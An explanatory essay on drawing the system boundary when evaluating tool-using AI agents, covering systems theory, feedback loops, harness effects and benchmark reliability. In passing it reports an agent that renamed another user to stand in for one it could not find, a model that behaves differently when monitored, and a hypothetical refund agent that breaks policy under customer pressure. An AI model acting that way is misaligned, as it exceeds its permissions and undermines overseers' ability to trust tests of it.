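# Drawing the System Boundary When Evaluating AI Agents That Use Tools

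## Systems, boundaries and feedback: the concepts needed

An AI agent combines a language model with software that lets it take actions such as looking things up, sending messages, changing records and spending money. Evaluating an agent means running it on tasks and scoring what happens. This is simple for a chatbot that answers a single question, because the test ends with the answer. An agent's actions change things, and those changes feed into its next inputs. The evaluator therefore has to decide what belongs to the system being tested and what belongs to its surroundings. Biologists and engineers faced the same problem in the mid-twentieth century with animals, steam engines and thermostats. Their vocabulary, which comes from general systems theory and cybernetics, fits AI agents fairly well, though not in every respect.

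### An agent that handles refunds

In an invented example, an online shop uses an agent to answer customers who want refunds. The agent contains a *model*, a trained network that turns a text (its *context*) into more text or proposed actions. The *harness*, which many papers call a "scaffold", is the program around the model that builds the context, runs the actions the model proposes, keeps its memory and decides when to stop. The model and harness together make up the *agent*. *Tools* are functions the agent can call to read from or act on something outside the model. This agent has two, one that reads orders and one that pays refunds. A customer writes in and replies to the agent. The agent also keeps a notes file from one customer to the next, with entries such as "the blue kettle often arrives cracked".

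The agent's measured accuracy depends on how much of the system the evaluator includes. Suppose the shop has a hundred past requests and knows the right outcome of each (these figures are also invented). Given the order, the refund policy and the complaint on one page, the model alone makes the right decision in 96 cases. When the harness builds the page instead, it cuts long order histories short, and five of those 96 decisions go wrong, leaving 91. The evaluator then connects the payment tool, which occasionally reports a failure after the money has gone through. The agent tries again and pays twice in four cases, so 87 customers end up with the exact sum due. Finally, the evaluator lets customers reply. Six of the thirteen bad outcomes are refusals of refunds that the shop owed. Those six customers complain, the agent looks again and pays, and the count rises to 93. Customers who received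 too much don't complain, so the seven remaining errors all cost the shop money.

These figures are all correct, but each describes a different system. The first describes the model, 91 the agent, 87 the agent with its tools, and 93 the agent, tools and customers together. Once the notes file is in use, there may be no single figure, because a note the agent writes after the tenth customer can change how it handles the eleventh. The same hundred requests in a different order could then give a different count.

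The *system under test* is everything whose behaviour the result should describe. The *system boundary* is the line the evaluator draws around it, and the *environment* is everything outside that line. A part can be present in a test without belonging to the system. For example, the evaluator may connect the real payment tool but count it as environment. The tool's false reports of failure are then a difficulty the agent has to handle, and the evaluator may ask whether a careful agent would have checked the balance before paying again. If the evaluator instead counts the tool as part of the system, the finding is that the shop's system sometimes pays twice.

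### Systems and their environments

The biologist Ludwig von Bertalanffy founded general system theory, the search for principles that hold for systems of any kind. His *General System Theory* (1968) defines systems as "sets of elements standing in interaction". He granted that this definition looks too vague to teach much, but replied that one can add conditions, as mathematicians do, and see what follows.

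Exchange with the surroundings distinguishes open systems from closed ones. Von Bertalanffy wrote that conventional physics dealt with closed systems, which it treats as isolated from their environment. Chemicals in a sealed vessel, for example, react until they reach equilibrium and then stop. A living organism is an open system. It takes in and gives off matter, breaks down and rebuilds its components, and maintains a steady state that is not equilibrium. Von Bertalanffy started from flows of matter, and systems theorists later added energy and information, so "open system" now usually means one that exchanges any of the three with its environment. Ryan (2008) concludes from this in *What is a Systems Approach?*, a survey of the field, that a system and its environment affect each other while a boundary keeps them from mixing, and that a system must always be understood in its context.

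The refund agent is open in this wide sense because order records and messages come in, and replies and payments go out. Its starting state therefore does not settle how a case will end. W. Ross Ashby's *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956) defines a state as any well-defined condition or property that an observer can recognise if it occurs again. For the refund agent, the starting state would be the model's weights, the harness's code and the text of the notes file when a request arrives. Even apart from the randomness in how models generate text, an evaluator can copy this state exactly and still see two runs end differently because the two customers answered differently.

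Conversely, different runs can arrive at the same place, which von Bertalanffy called *equifinality*. He held that in a closed system the initial conditions fix the final state, as the planets' current positions fix their later ones. An open system can reach the same final state from different starting points and by different paths. A normal sea urchin can grow from a whole egg, half of a divided egg, or two fused eggs. Young rats whose growth had stopped for lack of vitamins reached normal adult weight once they had a normal diet again. The embryologist Hans Driesch had taken the sea urchins as proof of a soul-like force in living things. Von Bertalanffy replied that no such force is required, because open systems *must* behave this way insofar as they reach a steady state.

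Suppose the shop owes a customer 40 euros. The agent may read the order and pay, ask for a photograph first and then pay, or refuse, receive a complaint and then pay. The account shows the same 40 euros each time. An evaluator who scores only the account treats these runs alike, while one who insists on a fixed order of steps will fail runs that did no harm. The account also would not show whether the agent opened three other customers' orders before finding the right one. Systems theory does not settle whether the path counts, so the evaluator has to decide. The observation that many routes can lead to one end state still applies to agents, but the argument from steady states does not, because a refund request comes to an end and nothing guarantees that all runs converge. Von Bertalanffy himself thought analogies "of little value" unless the same abstract model really applied to both things.

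### Feedback, negative and positive

A *feedback loop* is a path by which a system's output affects its later input. Ashby's *Design for a Brain* explains it with the governor that James Watt fitted to steam engines. The engine spins a pair of weights, which swing further apart as they spin faster. The distance between them sets the throttle, which controls the flow of steam to the engine. The steam affects the engine's speed, so a diagram with an arrow for each direct effect would form a closed loop.

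Von Bertalanffy drew the general scheme as a receptor that takes in a message, a centre that processes it, an effector that acts, and a return line that reports the result to the receptor. In the refund agent, the order-reading tool is the receptor, the model and harness are the centre, and the payment tool is the effector. The next reading of the order is the return line.

The loop's effect depends on its sign. According to Ryan, Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who proposed the name cybernetics for the study of control and communication in machines and animals, linked negative feedback to control and positive feedback to instability. Feedback is negative when the returning signal leads to action that reduces a deviation; the term does not mean that the results are bad. Suppose the agent overlooks one item and pays 25 of the 40 euros. It reads the order again, finds 15 euros outstanding,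 pays that amount, then finds nothing outstanding and stops.

The notes file can produce a positive feedback loop. Suppose a customer threatens to post a bad review, the agent grants a refund that the policy forbids, and the customer thanks it. The agent writes down that generosity ends complaints quickly. With that note in its context, it treats the next customer more generously, gets more thanks and writes a stronger note. Each deviation from the policy leads to a larger one. Ashby called this a "runaway" and identified it with what people ordinarily call a vicious circle.

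Let x be the deviation. Each pass around the loop adds k times x, so the new deviation is (1 + k)x. When the agent pays the exact sum outstanding, k is −1 and the deviation vanishes in one pass. If the notes file starts with one undue refund a day and k is 0.5, five passes raise that to 1.5 to the fifth power, or more than seven a day. A negative k does not guarantee stability. If k is below −2, each correction overshoots by more than the original error, so the deviation changes sign and grows with every pass. Ashby therefore made stability depend on the degree of the feedback as well as its sign.

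A feedback loop corrects only the deviation that its signal carries. This causes the double payments. The payment tool pays 40 euros but reports a failure, so the reported gap is still 40 euros when the true gap is zero. The agent pays again to close the reported gap, which creates an overpayment of 40 euros.

Ashby also gave a procedure for finding the arrows without knowing what is inside the machine. The experimenter holds all but two variables constant, sets the first at one value and then at another, and sees whether the second behaves differently. If it regularly does, the experimenter draws an arrow from the first to the second, then swaps them and tests the other direction. With the steam held constant, the engine's speed affects the governor's weights, but the weights do not affect the speed. An evaluator can do much the same to the refund agent by freezing the customer's messages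 and the notes file, varying what the payment tool reports, and watching what the model proposes. The work is slow when many parts interact. Four variables that all act on one another form twenty distinct circuits (six of two variables, eight of three and six of four). The refund agent lacks many of the possible arrows. For example, a customer cannot directly change the notes file.

### Three meanings of "closed"

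The word "closed" is ambiguous here because three communities use it with three unrelated meanings. In Von Bertalanffy's physics, a closed system exchanges nothing with its environment (many physicists now call this "isolated"), so no agent with a working tool is closed in that sense.

In control engineering, a closed *loop* is one in which output returns as input. A thermostat can run in a closed loop only because it exchanges something with the room, taking a temperature from the air and sending heat back. An open system can therefore operate in a closed loop, as the refund agent does. In a closed-loop test, the agent's outputs change its later inputs. In an open-loop test, the evaluator fixes the inputs in advance, for example by feeding the agent customer messages from old conversations regardless of its replies. The agent is still an open system in an open-loop test, since it still receives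 messages from outside.

A system has *informational closure* if, given its own present state, knowing the environment's present state does not improve predictions of the system's future. A system can exchange a great deal with its environment and still satisfy this condition.

The founders of the field would have objected to some of this mixing. Von Bertalanffy distinguished feedback systems from open systems, and described typical feedback systems as "open" to incoming information but "closed" to matter and energy. He argued that they regulate themselves through fixed arrangements, whereas an organism's more basic regulation comes from the free interplay of its processes. The economist Kenneth Boulding, whose nine levels of systems Ryan reproduces, put thermostats on the third level, under closed-loop control. He put open systems on the fourth, with flames and living cells, which maintain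 their own structure. By that standard the refund agent belongs with the thermostat, because it follows paths set by programmers and does not rebuild itself. It is an open system only in the later, wider sense, in which exchanging information is enough, and calling it one does not imply any of Von Bertalanffy's results about entropy or growing order.

### Where the line goes

In *Design for a Brain*, Ashby called the line between an organism and its environment "partly conceptual, and to that extent arbitrary". He thought the skin marks that line only for the anatomist's purposes. When a mechanic with an artificial arm repairs an engine, the arm can be counted as part of the mechanic or as part of the machinery he is struggling with. The same choice applies to the chisel in a sculptor's hand, and to the bones in the sculptor's arm if the subject of study is the nervous system. A child has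 to learn to chew without biting its own tongue, so the tongue is part of the environment of the child's cortex. In *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, Ashby remarked that whatever drives a clock also has no natural bounds, because it includes the mainspring, the stiffness of the brass and everything else that makes the clock go.

Some system boundaries are still better than others. Ryan treats a system as a perspective on the world, not as an objective property of some region of it, but he rejects the view that all perspectives are equally valid and holds that knowledge from a systems perspective can be as objective as any other knowledge. The purpose of an evaluation narrows the choice of boundary. A developer who must pick one of three models for an existing harness wants a boundary that isolates the model's contribution. The shop's owner wants to know what happens to the money, so the owner's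 boundary should include the payment tool too. Once someone has fixed the question and the boundary, the number of double payments is an objective fact.

Ashby also used "the system" to mean the organism and its environment together, and he warned readers not to credit the nervous system with a property of that whole. Finding out what each part contributed takes a separate examination. Evaluators could well adopt this warning, since the shop's 87 is a property of the whole system rather than of the model.

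Current writers on AI agents draw the system boundary in different places. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (Miehling, Natesan Ramamurthy and colleagues, 2025) defines an agent as a language model (or a model that also handles images and the like) with access to tools, and an agentic system as a collection of such agents that interact with people and the environment to reach some goal. The system therefore includes the tools and all the agents that share the task. The environment is everything outside that collection, including computers, other people, other agents and other agentic systems. If the shop added a second agent to screen requests for fraud, this definition would treat both agents and their tools as one system.

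*When Agents Fail* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) makes a finer division, separating the model, the harness and the environment, and describes the agent as a harness applied to a model. The harness turns raw signals into observations that the model can use, selects the context, manages retries and stopping, converts proposals into operations, saves memory, and enforces permissions and budgets. The environment holds the state of the task, such as files or application records, and both the environment and the criteria for success are outside the harness. The harness's memory is separate from the state of the environment. Under this scheme, the refund agent's notes file is part of the agent as long as the harness maintains it as memory, but the same notes in the shop's customer database would be part of the environment.

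The two groups ask different questions, so their views don't really conflict. Zhang and colleagues ask whether the model or the harness caused a run to fail, so they must be able to swap one while keeping the other fixed. They found that the ranking of harnesses changed from model to model. Miehling and colleagues ask what a collection of parts can do that no part can do alone, and a narrow boundary would leave out what they are looking for.

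### The case against judging models alone

Miehling and colleagues argue that AI research focuses too much on individual models and therefore underestimates both the capabilities and the risks of agentic systems. They define a system as having *functional agency* if it can generate actions towards an objective, represent how actions relate to outcomes, and adapt its behaviour when that relation changes. Systems can have each of these abilities to different degrees. A thermostat generates actions but neither represents outcomes nor adapts. In their account, a language model adapts within its context, but it represents outcomes only by associating responses with prompts, not by predicting what would happen if one intervened.

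They argue that a system can have a high degree of functional agency even if not every component does. Interaction can supply what the components lack, and a test of a single model would not detect what it adds. A tool that executes code lets a model try something and observe the result, which association alone does not offer. Agents that tell one another how confident they are could learn when to doubt themselves, as people in groups do. An agent that delegates part of a task to a second agent sets that agent a goal, so the pair has some power to choose goals that neither had alone. As the chain of delegation grows, the human's original instruction has less control over the goals along it.

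Miehling and colleagues support their account of the mechanisms with developmental psychology, neuroscience and the study of organisations. This research is mostly about humans, and they extend it to agents by analogy. As evidence of risk, they cite an experiment in a simulated workplace in which an agent could not find the user it was looking for, so it gave another user that name. This example fits their thesis well because the agent needed a tool that could rename users. Another example, a model that behaves differently when monitored, fits less well because it shows a single model misbehaving, which can be explained without a second agent or an emergent property.

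Their paper is a position paper and reports no experiments of its own. They write that the mechanisms "hint at possible emergent capabilities" and that nothing about them is automatic. In the most ambitious mechanism, causal reasoning emerges as a system reduces its prediction errors, but the authors know of no agentic system that explicitly uses the method they describe. Their premise that language models lack causal reasoning rests largely on studies from 2023, and newer models have since replaced the ones studied.

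The weakest point is perhaps the word "underestimates". Interaction can reduce capability as well as increase it, and Miehling and colleagues observe that agents do poorly on long tasks, largely because they have difficulty dealing with their environment. A result for the model alone may therefore be too low or too high, and it can be wrong in opposite directions about capability and risk. In the refund shop, the model's 96 is higher than any figure for the larger systems. The model's result also includes no double payments, because a model by itself cannot pay anyone.

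## Deciding what the result describes: the model or the whole agent

Before drawing a system boundary, an evaluator should write down the claim that the result has to support. It is usually one of three kinds. A research group may want to rank models, a company may want to choose between complete agents, and an operator may want an absolute success rate, such as the share of refund requests its agent will settle correctly next month. The same runs can be good evidence for one claim and poor evidence for another, because variation that is signal for one can be error for another.

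### The same scores under three claims

Suppose the refund shop tries two models in two harnesses, its own and one it could buy. On the hundred past requests they make this many correct decisions (all invented):

| | Shop's harness | Bought harness | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 91 | 85 | 88 |
| Model B | 88 | 90 | 89 |

Leaving chance aside, a shop that must choose one of these four agents should take model A in its own harness. The shop would benefit every day from A's good fit with that harness, so the fit is part of what the shop wants to measure. Someone who wants to know which model is better learns almost nothing from the table, because the models' averages differ by a single request and their order depends on the harness. For that question, A's good fit with one harness is a source of error in the comparison.

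If the bought harness had made both models get six more requests wrong, their ranking would have stayed the same. Anything that shifts every model's score equally leaves the ranking unchanged, provided that all the models face the same tasks in the same harnesses, but it still changes their absolute success rates. If next month's requests are harder than the old ones, 91 per cent is too high a forecast even if A stays ahead of B. Chance adds further uncertainty, since 91 correct decisions in a hundred are compatible with a long-run rate between about 84 and 95 per cent.

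### What limits the reliability of a model ranking

In statistics, the *object of measurement* is whatever a result is supposed to rank or rate. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) uses generalizability theory to work out how much the choice of object matters for agents. This method, which comes from psychological testing, splits the variance of scores into parts, one for each source of difference and one for each combination of sources. The claim being made determines which parts count as signal. Reliability, which runs from 0 to 1, is the signal's share of the variance that could affect the ranking.

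For a ranking of models on one benchmark, their formula is

reliability = V(model) / [V(model) + V(task–model)/t + V(model–harness)/h + V(residual)/(t × h)]

where V stands for a variance, t is the number of tasks and h the number of harnesses, and every model attempts the same t tasks in each of the h harnesses.

V(model) is the variance of the differences between models that persist across tasks and harnesses. V(task–model) is large if different tasks are hard for different models, and its effect shrinks as the evaluator adds tasks. V(model–harness) is large if some models do much better in some harnesses than the averages would predict, as model A does in the shop's harness. Its effect shrinks only if the evaluator adds harnesses. The residual is mostly random variation between runs, and its effect shrinks as the total number of runs grows. The formula has no term for a harness that helps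 every model equally, because such a harness cannot change the models' ranking.

Hardy and colleagues treat each run as a pass or a fail and express the variances in log-odds, the logarithm of the odds of passing. On that scale, their statistical model fixes the residual variance at π²/3, or about 3.29. The residual also includes any effect specific to one combination of model, task and harness, because leaderboards rarely repeat runs and such an effect can't be separated from chance without repeats.

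Suppose that V(model) is 1, V(task–model) is 1, V(model–harness) is 0.5 and the residual is 3.29. (Only the last of these comes from the paper.) With one harness and 100 tasks, the reliability is 1/(1 + 0.01 + 0.5 + 0.033), or about 0.65. Almost all of the error comes from the harness term. The evaluator could instead run 25 tasks in each of four harnesses, which is still 100 runs per model:

| Design | Runs per model | Reliability of the model ranking |
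|---|---|---|
| 100 tasks, one harness | 100 | 0.65 |
| 50 tasks, two harnesses | 100 | 0.77 |
| 25 tasks, four harnesses | 100 | 0.83 |
| Unlimited tasks, one harness | unlimited | 0.67 |
| Unlimited tasks, four harnesses | unlimited | 0.89 |

With one harness, even an unlimited number of tasks would raise the reliability only from 0.65 to 0.67, because the 0.5 stays in the denominator however large t becomes. Adding three harnesses raises it far more without requiring extra runs, although the formula leaves out the work of setting up each harness. If the persistent differences and the errors both follow normal distributions, an evaluation with a reliability of 0.65 ranks two randomly chosen models correctly about 80 per cent of the time, compared with about 87 per cent at a reliability of 0.83.

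Suppose a developer will only ever use one harness and wants the model that works best in it. Fit with that harness is part of what the developer wants to measure, so the 0.5 counts as signal instead of error. The same 100 runs per model then give 1.5/(1.5 + 0.01 + 0.033), or 0.97, which is more than good enough for this decision even though the runs are too unreliable for a general ranking of models.

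### How reliable the existing leaderboards are

Hardy and colleagues fitted their statistical model to 29,923 runs from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a public collection of agent results on nine benchmarks. The runs cover 13 harnesses and 54 models, counting each reasoning setting of a model as a separate model. They could check the general pattern on 13 more benchmarks from a smaller data set, the Harbor Index.

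In the same runs on the nine leaderboard benchmarks, reliability was between 0.94 and 0.99 for ranking fixed pairs of model and harness, and between 0.15 and 0.84 for ranking models alone. When the pair is what's being measured, differences between harnesses and in how well model and harness fit together count as signal, and all the remaining error shrinks as the number of tasks grows. Enough tasks will therefore settle a ranking of pairs, but not a ranking of models. Hardy and colleagues estimate that an infinite number of similar tasks would raise the reliability of a model ranking by at most 0.10. On Online-Mind2Web, a web-browsing benchmark that already has 300 tasks, it would rise from 0.148 to 0.153. On the assumptions above, a reliability of 0.15 puts two models in the right order about 63 per cent of the time, not much better than chance.

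Hardy and colleagues also estimated how closely rankings of the same models on the same tasks would agree between two harnesses. On a scale from 0 to 1, agreement ranged from 0.15 on Online-Mind2Web to 0.85 on CORE-Bench Hard, a benchmark of scientific programming. One reason for poor agreement is that harnesses change *which* tasks an agent solves. In the pooled data, they estimated an 84 per cent probability that success on particular tasks varied more with the harness than with the model. An agent can therefore solve different tasks under two harnesses and still get the same total score.

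The exact figures are less certain than the pattern. Six of the nine benchmarks had runs from only two harnesses, and many combinations of model and harness were missing, so the estimates of model–harness variance rest on few comparisons. The 95 per cent interval for the agreement on Online-Mind2Web runs from 0.004 to 0.577. The results also depend on which models are on the leaderboard. If they are all about equally good, V(model) is small and the reliability will be low however well the benchmark works. The calculation also assumes that the harnesses in the data are a sample from a wider population, so anyone who wants to rank models "in general" still has to say which harnesses count.

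Hardy and colleagues found absolute scores less reliable than rankings on every benchmark. This is to be expected, because the difficulty of the tasks and the general quality of the harness cancel when models are compared with each other, but not in an absolute score. A claim that a model has passed a fixed threshold therefore needs better evidence than a claim that it outperforms other models.

If the claim is about many kinds of task, it helps to spread the runs over several benchmarks. A model's special advantage on one benchmark is then a source of error, and each added benchmark reduces its effect. For the same number of tasks, projected reliability rose from about 0.44 with one benchmark to 0.75 with all nine. The full leaderboard cost more than $47,000 to run. A balanced selection of tasks was projected to be about as reliable for $19,000, and 14 tasks per benchmark would have reached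 a reliability of about 0.71 for $8,144. The adjusted rankings also agreed better than plain averages with four benchmarks outside the leaderboard, though three of those four comparisons involved only six or seven models. None of this would help the refund shop, whose agent does only one kind of task.

### Studies that run the same models in several harnesses

Leaderboards contain whatever combinations people happened to submit. A *crossed* design runs every model in every harness on the same tasks. Zhang and colleagues, whose division between model, harness and environment came up earlier, did this in *When Agents Fail* with four harnesses, four models and six benchmarks, repeating each task four times. (One of the models could not read images and so sat out two benchmarks.) Here are the average scores, out of 100, of two of the models on SWE-bench-45, which consists of 45 programming tasks,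 and LOCA-Bench, which tests planning over long contexts:

| Harness | DeepSeek V4 Flash, SWE-bench-45 | MiniMax M3, SWE-bench-45 | DeepSeek V4 Flash, LOCA-Bench | MiniMax M3, LOCA-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepAgents | 31.1 | 31.1 | 20.7 | 24.0 |
| OpenCode | 32.2 | 62.8 | 31.0 | 21.0 |
| Pi CLI | 35.6 | 52.2 | 29.0 | 12.7 |
| Codex CLI | 36.1 | 30.6 | 50.7 | 87.0 |

On the programming tasks, MiniMax leads DeepSeek by about 31 points in OpenCode and trails it by about 6 in Codex CLI. With only 45 tasks, the 6-point gap could well be chance, but the 31-point gap is unlikely to be. The choice of harness makes little difference to DeepSeek's score on these tasks but can double MiniMax's. Yet the harness in which MiniMax scores lowest on the programming tasks is the one in which it scores highest on LOCA-Bench, by 63 points. Its LOCA-Bench score in that harness also beats the 76 that GPT-5.5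 scored in Codex CLI, which OpenAI makes for its own models.

Zhang and colleagues also recorded a *valid completion rate*, the share of runs that end normally and submit work the grader can assess, whether or not it is right. This separates agents that failed at the task from those that crashed or never submitted. A higher rate does not always mean a higher score. On ClawMark, a benchmark of office work spread over several days, the model Kimi K2.7 completed every run validly in Codex CLI but scored 12 out of 100. In DeepAgents it completed 53 per cent of its runs validly and scored 59. The researchers also looked for runs in which the model stated an action in its reasoning but left it out of its response. They found this in 40 per cent of Kimi's runs in Pi CLI, where it also scored about 12, but those runs scored barely lower than the others, which leaves most of the gap in scores unexplained.

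To see which pairs do better or worse than their model and harness averages predict, they computed *interaction residuals*. Suppose all pairs together complete 80 per cent of their runs validly, one model averages 85 and one harness averages 75. The expected rate for that pair is 85 + 75 − 80, or 80. If it reaches 88, its residual is +8. These residuals measure valid completion, not success at the task, but they apply the same idea as the model–harness variance to each pair. Kimi in Codex CLI had a residual of −17.6 on SWE-bench-45 and +14.4 on LOCA-Bench. Its average over all six benchmarks was +0.1, so someone who saw only the average would miss these differences.

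Fit is not all that matters, however, because some harnesses are better than others for the kinds of task that Zhang and colleagues sampled. When they compared each harness with the best one for each model and benchmark, OpenCode ranked first overall, and it stayed first whichever single model or benchmark they left out. The order of the other harnesses was not stable. An evaluator who can use only one harness still has some reason to avoid the worst.

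### Whether the harness matters more than the model

*Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) makes a stronger claim, arguing that for long tasks and models of similar ability, the harness often determines the score more than the model does. Part of the evidence is a set of cases in which the same model ran in different harnesses. In the figures the paper relays, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9 per cent on the programming benchmark SWE-bench Pro in a standard harness and 55.4 per cent in Claude Code, a harness made by the model's developer, Anthropic, while six leading models in the standard harness were only 4.9 points apart. On a small version of SWE-bench Verified, another programming benchmark, Claude Sonnet 4.5 fell from 68 to 34 per cent when a general-purpose harness replaced a specialised one, and o4-mini fell by almost 48 points. The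 software company Vercel reported that one of its agents went from 80 to 100 per cent after its tools were cut from 15 to 2.

Cases like these show that large gaps occur, but they are a poor guide to how common such gaps are, because people are more likely to report a change that made a difference. Zhang, Xu and colleagues acknowledge that different teams built the public harnesses with different budgets, and that the harnesses differ in too many ways to identify the cause of a gap.

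They therefore ran a small crossed experiment on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, with two runs for each combination. The minimal harness had no retries and no compression of long contexts. The improved one added both, and the full one also checked the agent's work and could return to an earlier state. Their results, in per cent, were:

| | Minimal | Improved | Full |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5 | 56.5 | 65.5 |
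| GPT-5.4 | 55.0 | 58.5 | 63.5 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0 | 59.0 | 60.5 |

The variance across harnesses for a given model averaged 18.48, which is 7.8 times the average variance across models for a given harness (2.37). Much of this difference comes from the experiment's design, because the experimenters picked models that were close together on a leaderboard and deliberately built harnesses that differed. They say that the ratio is not universal.

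The ratio also doesn't measure how much the harness affects the ranking of the models. About 16.7 of the 18.48 comes from the average improvement across the three models as the harness gets better, and an improvement they all share cannot change their ranking. The other 1.8 comes from the interaction between model and harness, which can. That is still about three times the variance of the models' own averages (0.6), but it includes chance variation between runs. The paper reports six reversals among nine comparisons of two models in two harnesses, and we would expect four or five if the three models differed only by chance. The experiment is good evidence that a better harness raises scores, but much weaker evidence that these models change rank for any reason other than chance.

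Hardy and colleagues, with far more data, could not say whether models or harnesses differ more on average, and put the probability at about 50 per cent either way. So it has not yet been shown that the harness generally matters more than the model. There is better evidence that a ranking obtained in one harness may not hold in another, and this narrower claim is the one that matters to evaluators.

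A third experiment shows how easily noise can be mistaken for a harness effect. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (Zhang, Motaali and colleagues, 2026) tested three models in the four harnesses that come with τ-bench, a customer service benchmark similar to the refund shop. Changing the harness moved one model's score by as much as 0.267. GPT-4o tied with Claude Sonnet 4.6 in one harness and came last in another. But each combination had only 15 tasks, each run once, so 0.267 is a difference of four tasks. At scores near one half, the standard error of such a difference is about 0.18, and this was the largest of many possible differences. The paper reports that none of its significance tests found an effect and that the noise was about as large as the spread, and it presents the result only as an estimate.

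Their main experiment is more decisive because the harness left the model almost nothing to do. The task was to collect trade records from an unreliable data service. The original harness retried failed requests, fetched every page, removed duplicates and submitted the result by itself. On one task, seven models submitted byte-identical results in every run. On the published leaderboard, a script with no language model scored 96.8, against 97.5 for the best agents. Once the models had to do these steps themselves, four got everything right, one was right in two runs of five, and two failed every time. The authors conclude that a score reflects a model's ability only if the model makes the decisions that the ability consists of. If the harness does very little, however, the score may instead reflect the model's stamina for clerical work. With some help from a harness, Llama-3.3-70B retrieved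 about 83 per cent of the records, but it scored zero when it also had to write out and submit the whole list.

### The dispute over ARC-AGI-3

This question became a public argument over ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of small turn-based games. The player gets no instructions and has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. The score depends on how many actions the player needs compared with people, not only on how many games it solves. In September 2026 the benchmark's makers published two scores for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's leading model. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives its best score as 62.7 per cent in the Standard harness and 99.9 per cent in the Provider Adapter harness.

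In the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes that it chooses to write down. The Provider Adapter uses features that the model's own developer designed. In OpenAI's case it preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and uses compaction, which replaces a long history with a summary. The effect depends heavily on how much reasoning the model may do:

| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
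|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Changing the reasoning setting moves Astra's score by 45 points in the Standard harness and by about 3 in the adapter. Astra scores higher in the adapter with no reasoning than in the Standard harness with maximum reasoning. The best adapter run also cost less, at about $19,000 compared with $26,000 in the Standard harness.

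ARC Prize tests every model in the same minimal harness to make scores comparable between companies and to keep out human knowledge of the games. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reported a test with Duke University in which Claude Opus 4.6, in a hand-built harness, scored 97.1 per cent on a game the builders knew and 0 per cent on an unfamiliar one. Most of the skill in the first result evidently came from the builders.

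OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), published two months before Astra's release, argues for testing with the developer's own settings. It attributes the low score of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to the official harness, which deleted the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game afresh each time. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the history exceeded 175,000 characters. With reasoning retained and compaction switched on, the score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, and the model produced about a sixth as much output. OpenAI trains its models with these features and uses them in its products, so its settings are the better test for a claim about what customers will get.

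The Duke result does not count against these settings, because retained reasoning contains no hints about the games. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, made the same distinction, ruling out harnesses built for the benchmark but accepting general settings that any customer can use. He conceded that different settings for different companies create "a potential parity issue", which he would tolerate as long as everyone reports the settings and the cost.

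Both sides also face the objection that a harness that treats every model alike may still suit some better than others. Models do better in the Standard harness if they write good notes, so a model trained to rely on preserved reasoning will do worse in it than one trained to take notes, even if the two are equally good at learning games. Zhang, Xu and colleagues argue more generally that any standard harness contains design choices that interact with the properties of the models. They still accept a common harness as a valid way to compare models, as long as nobody assumes the result holds outside it. That seems right. The objection shows that no harness is neutral, but models can still be compared under stated conditions.

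Comparisons that mix the conditions are harder to defend. In *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, The Next Web traced how Astra's 99.9 per cent spread alongside the 7.8 per cent that GPT-5.6 Sol had scored on the official leaderboard, and admitted that its own coverage had paired them too. Astra scored 99.9 with the adapter, while Sol scored 7.8 in the Standard harness. The difference is still very large when both use the Standard harness, where Astra scored 62.7.

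ARC Prize now plans to publish both kinds of score. Readers can use the Standard score to rank models in that harness, and OpenAI's customers can learn more from the adapter score about the system they will use. Publishing both still doesn't provide a crossed design, in which every model runs in every harness. If every company's model runs with that company's own features, model and harness change together, and readers cannot tell which of them produced a difference in scores. Using the Standard harness for every model avoids this problem, but testing on more games would not reveal how much the ranking depends on that one harness.

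## Tracing the feedback loops and what happens when a test cuts one

A claim about a whole agent usually depends on feedback loops, but few tests run all of them. An evaluator who replays old customer messages cuts the loop through the customer, and one who empties the notes file before every request cuts the loop through memory. Either choice may be sensible, but it changes what the result means. The evaluator should find the loops before deciding which ones the test can leave out.

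### Drawing the loops

The loops are easiest to find on a diagram:

1. Draw a node for every part that can hold or change information. For the refund agent these are the model, the harness, the notes file, the two tools, the order records and the customer. Parts outside the system boundary belong on the diagram too, because a loop can leave the system and come back.
2. Draw an arrow for every flow from one part to another, including flows that nobody designed.
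3. Follow the arrows out from the model until they lead back to it. Each such path is a loop.
4. For each loop, write down how long an effect takes to return, which part holds it in the meantime, and whether the test lets the loop run.

A test can cut a loop by fixing an input in advance, resetting the part that holds the effect, or ending too early. A test that lasts an hour cuts every loop with a delay of a week, even if it includes all the loop's parts.

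Imagine that the shop's evaluator replays a hundred old requests with the customers' original messages, a working copy of the order records and an empty notes file at the start of each request. The loops, from the fastest to the slowest, are:

| Loop | Delay | What holds the effect | Does this test run it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's own text returns in its context | Seconds | The context | Yes |
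| A payment changes the order record, which the agent reads again | Seconds to days | The order records | Yes, within one request |
| A note affects how the agent handles later requests | Hours to weeks | The notes file | No, the file starts empty |
| Customers and other agents react to what the agent does | Minutes to months | The customers and the other agents | No, the messages are fixed |

The first loop exists in every agent that takes more than one step, because the harness puts the model's earlier text back into the context. An evaluator who tests an agent on old conversations can cut this loop by accident by leaving in replies written by human staff. The agent then always continues from somebody else's words instead of its own.

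The second loop runs through something outside the agent, so the effect persists even when the harness shortens the context. The third runs through memory between episodes. The fourth has a fast branch, in which a single customer answers within minutes, and a slow one, in which customers in general may take months to learn that threatening a bad review works. If the shop also had an agent that screened requests for fraud, that agent might become stricter as refunds rose, which would change the requests that reach the first agent.

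The terms "open-loop" and "closed-loop" therefore describe individual loops better than whole tests. The shop's replay test is closed-loop for the agent's text and payments, and open-loop for its notes and its customers.

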